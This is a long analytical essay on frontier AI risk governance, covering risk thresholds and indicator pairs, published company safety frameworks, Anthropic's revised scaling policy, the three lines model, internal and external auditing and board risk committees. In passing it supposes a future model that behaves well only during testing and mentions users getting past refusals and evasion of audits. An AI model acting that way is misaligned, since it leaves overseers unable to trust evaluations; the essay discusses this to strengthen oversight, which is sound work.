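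The best argument for risk thresholds is that they limit risk itself, which is what the public cares about. A company can comply with a badly chosen capability threshold while its model is dangerous in some other way. Risk thresholds also let a company hold the risks from hacking and biological weapons to the same standard, although risk estimates alone would allow that. A limit set in advance is harder to relax once a launch is near. A regulator who sets a risk threshold also doesn't have to prescribe today's safeguards, so companies remain free to find better or cheaper ones.

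The main objection to setting a risk limit is that risk estimates are unreliable. A company that cannot change the limit will be tempted to lower its estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or having different people estimate different steps of an attack so that none of them controls the total. Critics also object that a general-purpose technology has too many effects for its developer to answer for, but a limit can be set to cover only some of them, for example attacks by users but not lost jobs. Setting a limit also requires someone to decide what a life is worth and how much future generations count. Companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model, so the difficulty seems a reason to start the discussion early.

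Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold should not be the only basis for a decision. For example, a company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax according to a risk estimate because it has good reason to distrust that estimate.

Letting managers overrule the limit is sensible given how doubtful the estimates are, but it weakens the case for having a limit. The limit no longer guarantees that managers act on their estimates, and they can again find reasons afterwards why the risk was acceptable. The paper's most promising answer is to require a fixed response whenever a risk estimate exceeds the limit, such as notifying the board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or running another round of outside tests. Managers would then have to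 respond to a doubtful estimate, though it could not stop a release by itself.

### From a limit to a safeguard

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the risk threshold more authority. The company starts by stating its threshold, preferably as the yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where damage is hard to measure, the company can instead state the yearly chance of an event, such as a 10% chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

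The company then builds a risk model, estimating the probability of each step from an ability to a harm, and derives pairs of indicators from it. The key risk indicator (KRI) is usually a test score, and the company sets the level at which it must act. The key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, and the company sets the level the KCI must reach once the model reaches the KRI level. Choosing any two of the risk threshold, the KRI level and the KCI level determines the third. The company keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release. If it can't reach the required KCI level, it must halt development until it can.

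Campos and colleagues give a fictional example based on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of them (the KRI), the company must maintain security level 3 (the KCI) to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The security level describes how well the model is protected against theft. A real company would need a second KCI for customers who misuse the model without stealing it, such as how often they get past its refusals.

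For models that could cause harm on their own initiative, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that the models won't do so. They add that, as of early 2025, no one had shown that any method could give strong assurance of this for language models. Taken literally, the halt rule would stop a company from developing such a model until someone finds a method that can.

The arithmetic behind a pair is simple. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of a major attack per year, and the risk model puts the chance at 4% without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least 75% of the risk, because

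required reduction = 1 − (risk threshold ÷ risk without safeguards) = 1 − (1% ÷ 4%) = 75%

If a more capable model raises the unmitigated chance from 4% to 8%, the safeguards must remove 87.5% of the risk, up from 75%, to stay within a 1% limit. The share of the risk that may get through falls from 25% to 12.5%, and it halves again each time the unmitigated chance doubles.

The 4% would have to come largely from expert judgment. Campos and colleagues suggest using a Delphi survey to ask experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way form a test whose scores correspond to levels of risk. They concede in a footnote that such links between abilities and risks remain hard to establish.

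The inputs are uncertain enough to change the result substantially. Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the increase in risk. If the 4% is ten times too high, the company needs no safeguards, and if it is ten times too low, the true figure is 40% and safeguards must remove 97.5% of the risk. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to add a safety margin to allow for such uncertainty. Aiming for 0.5% instead of 1% would raise the required reduction from 75% to 87.5%, which is enough to cover a modest error but not a tenfold one.

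The effectiveness of controls is also uncertain. Suppose tests show that the safeguards block 90% of misuse attempts. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts will still succeed at least once about 65% of the time. If one success is enough for the attack, the safeguards reduce the risk from that person by only about 35%.

### What twelve companies had committed to

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to state the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, policies for identifying, assessing and limiting such risks. Stelling and colleagues, also at SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria.

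The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that covers limits. Companies could therefore improve by copying each other, but some of what SaferAI asks for does not exist anywhere in the industry.

No company stated a limit that combines probability and severity, though several described severity alone. OpenAI defined harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither stated how likely such an event must be before the company has to act, so an outsider could not tell whether a 0.01% or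 5% chance would breach the policy. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models.

The indicators were similarly vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative KRI thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None gave a figure for how well safeguards against misuse must work, such as a maximum rate at which users can get past a model's refusals. The four companies that came closest to a firm promise to halt each scored only 50% for it. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may" shut a system down.

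The scores call for some caution because SaferAI graded companies' documents, not their practice. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company could score well by making promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one set far too high. SaferAI took the criteria from its own framework, and it helped write the safety framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. These problems affect the finding about missing limits least, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

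### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since rewritten the framework that scored highest. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy did not quantify "acceptable", but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

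Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the industry recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument", for instance that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm with a model's help. The recommendations include no numerical risk threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

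Some of the policy's capability thresholds are more precise. One applies when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. But the company revised this definition in April and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The reports increase openness, but they replace a limit on risk with a comparison of risks and benefits. In the UK nuclear scheme, no benefit can justify a risk above the upper bound. Anthropic's policy has no such bound that applies in all circumstances.

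Anthropic (2026) described these reports as ones that "quantify risk", but they give their overall ratings in words. The first report rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Reviewers can dispute the reasoning behind such ratings, but they can't check whether the risk is acceptable without a stated limit.

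The same report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. A continuously measured KCI might have revealed the gap sooner.

### Measuring risk against competitors

Anthropic says it made the change because total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

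Other companies also refer to their competitors. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind could justify releasing a model by citing its small increase in risk over competitors' models. Both criteria are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline.

Marginal risk is often the right measure. Criminals hacked hospitals long before language models existed, so a developer should answer only for the increase in cybercrime its model causes. But that comparison uses a world without such models as the baseline. If the baseline is competitors' models instead, it can rise with each release. If each new model adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with what rivals already offer, every release stays within a one-point limit,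 yet eight releases raise the chance by four points. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to boiling a frog. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

European transport regulators also require new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. This keeps total risk from rising when a new system replaces an old one, as a new signalling system usually does. But a new AI model usually adds to those already available, so total risk can rise even if the new model is as safe as existing ones.

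Anthropic's current policy partly guards against this drift. When a decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and a separate trust must approve the Risk Report. If the company judges that the absolute risk across the industry is high, it must also explain how its competitors' safeguards compare and what it has done to warn the public. It promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay them if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

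Neither promise covers a close race against competitors with poor safeguards. Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but a close race is when commercial pressure is greatest and a firm limit would matter most. There is a serious argument that one company's pause might do little good in such a race. That argument supports a limit that binds every company, which no company can impose on its competitors.

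### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to set them through democratic processes. Choosing a threshold is partly an ethical decision. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, and engineering alone can't determine how much stricter those limits should be. A company has no special authority to set limits on behalf of people who will never buy its product, and it profits from lenient ones.

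Anthropic largely agrees. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Outsiders would then make the final judgment, but still without a numerical limit on risk.

Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own thresholds, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign of companies doing this. A provisional limit from a company would still be useful, because the public could object to a stated 1% and notice if the company later raised it to 2%.

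Regulators would face difficulties too. Companies know most about what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and which targets are weak, so neither can estimate the risk well alone. A regulator would also have to check the companies' figures, and might need to produce its own. Even a well-informed national regulator answers only to its own public, though the models it approves could harm people anywhere.

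## Who owns, checks and oversees risk inside an AI company

An AI company's own employees usually produce the risk estimate that is compared with the limit, no matter who sets the limit. Many of them built the AI model and want it released. Companies in other industries deal with this by dividing risk management among people with different incentives, most often using the three lines model. It separates the people who own risks, those who advise and challenge the owners, and independent internal auditors.

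The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known version of the three lines of defense model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) sets out who would take each role at an AI company.

### One release decision

Suppose the company with the hacking model will accept at most a 1% chance per year that the model contributes to a major attack.

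The research and product teams own this risk. They test the model, train it to refuse certain requests, vet customers and estimate the residual risk. Each project has a responsible manager, and an executive such as the chief technology officer is ultimately responsible. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between two executives, because that dilutes it. In this case the teams put the risk at 0.5% and recommend release.

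A chief risk officer and a small staff help and challenge the teams. They might supply a method for surveying experts, then ask why the testers gave the model only one attempt at each hacking task. The teams repeat the tests with more attempts, and their estimate rises to 0.8%. Campos and colleagues stress that the risk officer should not make the release decision, because whoever makes it is under deadline pressure.

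Internal audit then examines whether the company's methods for estimating and controlling the risk work. Auditors can recalculate an estimate, sit in on meetings, or ask an engineer to break a security rule and see whether anyone notices. In this case, they find that the teams left out three specialists who gave the highest estimates, and that nobody reads the misuse alerts at weekends.

The board therefore receives two reports. The risk officer estimates the risk at 0.8%, which is within the limit. The head of internal audit says that the figure is unreliable and that one of the safeguards behind it works only five days a week. Most directors are part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them. With both reports, they can ask for a new estimate, delay the release or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive.

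Large technology companies already have risk and internal audit teams, but Schuett found that these mostly deal with threats to the business, such as lawsuits. Schuett would extend their work to the harm AI could do to society. Smaller AI developers would have to create an internal audit team or give the job to at least one person. Schuett would generally not ask existing safety, ethics or policy teams to do the risk officer's work, because those teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

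Schuett expects three main benefits: clear roles will expose risks that nobody manages because two teams each think the other is managing them, auditors will find practices that look good on paper but fail in use, and the board will be better able to oversee management.

Critics of the model argue that product teams still earn more by taking risks than by reducing them, and that risk staff often lack the expertise to challenge product teams or drift toward their view. Risk staff may also see only what the product teams choose to show them. Extra layers can make everyone less careful, since people in each layer rely on the others. Schuett accepts that these are shortcomings but thinks they depend largely on how a company implements the model.

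In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the three lines of defence model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Existing studies cover only internal audit, and some measure only perceptions. In one, based on 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones.

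### What internal auditors would do, and what they would cost

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), revised in 2024 as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes the fuller case for internal audit. The argument is strongest where a company tests its own models. Developers may not test for some abilities, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and the people who run the tests may play down bad results because they want to release the model. A future model might also behave well only during testing. Auditors could check how the company chooses its tests, challenge its reading of the results, and find out whether staff follow the company's safety framework or treat it as a formality.

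Internal audit could also take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager has threatened to fire them could raise a concern with a team outside that manager's control, without making dangerous information public.

Internal audit seems to cost little. Schuett suggests starting with a chief auditor and two full-time staff, and growing to three to five staff within two years. Delayed releases could be a much bigger drawback. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have added weeks or months. The benefits depend on able auditors, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Auditors may also come to side with senior management. Schuett calls internal audit an extra layer of defence and doubts that current auditing practice will be enough as AI approaches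 human-level ability.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into a set of design choices. Auditors can examine the model (whether its refusals hold up), the systems around it (whether alerts lead to suspended accounts) or its governance (whether the right people approved the release, with the right information). Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its refusals. Findings about governance last longest and cost least, but they can show that procedures exist without showing that they work. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, yet it had not patched software flaws it knew about.

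It is hard to decide how often to audit. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a company that kept that pace would release about three between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for governance, audit the riskiest areas more often, and check some technical controls automatically and continuously.

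Auditors also need access to more than policies and organisation charts, which show only what the company intends to do. They need interviews and incident records to learn what staff actually do, and system logs or the model itself to test technical safeguards. But each extra person with access to the model gives thieves another way to reach it. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. Where access is too risky even with these precautions, they say auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

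Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for their expertise. The chief auditor keeps control of the plan and the most sensitive material, and reports directly to the board. This looks like the best of their options, though the auditors still work for the company they audit.

### What outside auditors can add

Outside auditors are more independent, but they usually see less and stay for a shorter time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an outside audit justifies.

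| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the areas sampled; sustained concealment |
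| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, only level 1 was in use, and only in early pilots. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

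After a level 1 audit of the hacking model, the auditors might truthfully report that they found no evidence that it reliably helps with new kinds of attack. They could still have missed a version with weaker refusals that the company made for one large customer, or a poorly protected server from which a thief could copy the model. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" because the auditors treat one part of the company as representative of the whole. At level 2, auditors interview staff from several departments and check that the model they tested is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

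A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would therefore require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Internal auditors can't have that protection, but they can follow a problem all year and see material that the company would never share with outsiders. Schuett recommends using both internal and external auditors.

### What the board can do with what it learns

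A board can act on these reports only if some of its members have the time and knowledge to question them. Listed companies in the United States must have an audit committee, and large banks must also have a risk committee. American banking rules require an independent director to chair the risk committee and at least one member to have experience managing risk at a large firm. The chief risk officer reports both to this committee and to the chief executive. The risk committee can concentrate on how much risk the bank is taking, while the audit committee checks whether the bank's controls and figures are reliable. Bank regulators focused much more on risk officers and risk committees after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

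OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest equivalent at a frontier AI company. According to the safety framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, this board committee can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. Below it, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews test results and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The framework did not mention internal audit. A committee in that position can stop a release, but it may have to rely on management for the information it needs to decide when to do so.

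Anthropic had no designated board risk committee under the version of its safety policy that Stelling and colleagues graded. Its full board approved the policy and received reports on models' abilities and safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some of the directors, received the same reports, and the company had to consult it on policy changes. Under the current policy, the trust must also approve some of the company's Risk Reports.

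Anthropic's trust faces less commercial pressure than a bank's risk committee, whose members are directors of the bank. But a risk committee regularly hears from a risk officer whose job is to challenge the business. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision on releases together with the chief executive, and so could hardly give the trust an independent view of those decisions.

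The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, follows the three lines model closely. Under it, signatories assign four responsibilities. Oversight can go to a board committee or another independent body, and ownership to the executives who run research or products. Support and monitoring can go to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the activities that create the risk. Assurance, which means checking whether all of this is adequate, can go to a chief auditor. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets companies choose who does the assurance work and how to organise it, so a signatory could comply with anything from a well-staffed audit team to a small one with little access.

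Few companies had described such a structure when Stelling and colleagues graded their safety frameworks. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A hypothetical company that matched the best score on every risk governance criterion would have received 75%, the highest such figure for any part of the study. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The companies did better on rules for deciding whether to release a model, where ten scored at least 50%.

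A company can score zero even if it has auditors. Meta scored zero, though Schuett notes that the big technology companies all seem to have an internal audit function. Meta's safety framework gave that team no part in checking AI risks. This should be easier to fix than the lack of a numerical risk limit, since the company already has the staff and other industries have long experience to copy. But Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from those industries, so we can't tell from the scores whether copying their practices would make AI safer.

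### Real checks or better paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubted that such structures made even banks safer. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis, Power argued that ERM follows the "logic of the audit trail". Staff learn to produce records that an auditor can check, and the organisation comes to treat good records as good risk management. Power also objected to treating risk appetite as one fixed quantity that a board can set and pass down, arguing that it emerges from a continuing process in which people's values matter as much as their measurements. ERM also stops at the boundary of the organisation, while the crisis spread through the links between banks.

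Campos and colleagues, by contrast, see auditors as the remedy for empty routine. They argue that without regular independent checks, risk management can quickly deteriorate and become "purely performative". Power feared the same outcome but saw the demand for auditable evidence as part of the cause.

If auditors check only whether the company with the hacking model completed its risk register, they will encourage staff to write better registers. They could instead create a suspicious account on a Saturday and see whether anyone suspends it, a test the company could not pass with good paperwork. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, Anthropic's promise of outside reviews was closer to the first kind of audit. It covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its process without checking whether the process reduced the risk.

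Better auditing does not answer Power's point about links between firms. An internal auditor has no authority to examine a competitor. Several AI companies might each pass their own audits while all relying on the same flawed software, or while criminals combine help from several models that each seem safe alone. Someone with access to all the companies would have to look for such problems.

Studies of banks offer some evidence on whether risk officers and committees work. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each bank on the strength and independence of its risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had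 fewer bad loans during it and lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their shares on the worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that among 157 large American banks over the same years, those that appointed a chief risk officer later held more of the new and complex derivatives that regulators hoped such officers would restrain. The paper gives two explanations. Many risk officers saw their job as increasing shareholder value and favoured derivatives for that purpose, and traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk.

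These findings can both be true. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk function had, while Pernell and colleagues looked at what followed the appointment of a risk officer, who might have had little power. The studies also measured risk differently, and a bank can use some derivatives to reduce its losses. Neither study is an experiment. A cautious bank may both strengthen its risk team and make safer loans, in which case the team accounts for less of the reduction in risk.

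The bank studies give some reason to care more about a risk officer's standing in an AI company than about the title, and to ask what the officer is trying to protect. A powerful risk officer who serves only the shareholders could help the company take more risks that fall on other people.

The studies can't show whether the same structures would prevent a catastrophe that falls mainly on the public. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by losses to a bank's shareholders, who have a strong reason to want a risk officer to prevent those losses. Banks also have government supervisors who inspect their books and rules that make them hold capital against losses, and a frontier AI company wouldn't get either by copying a bank's committees.
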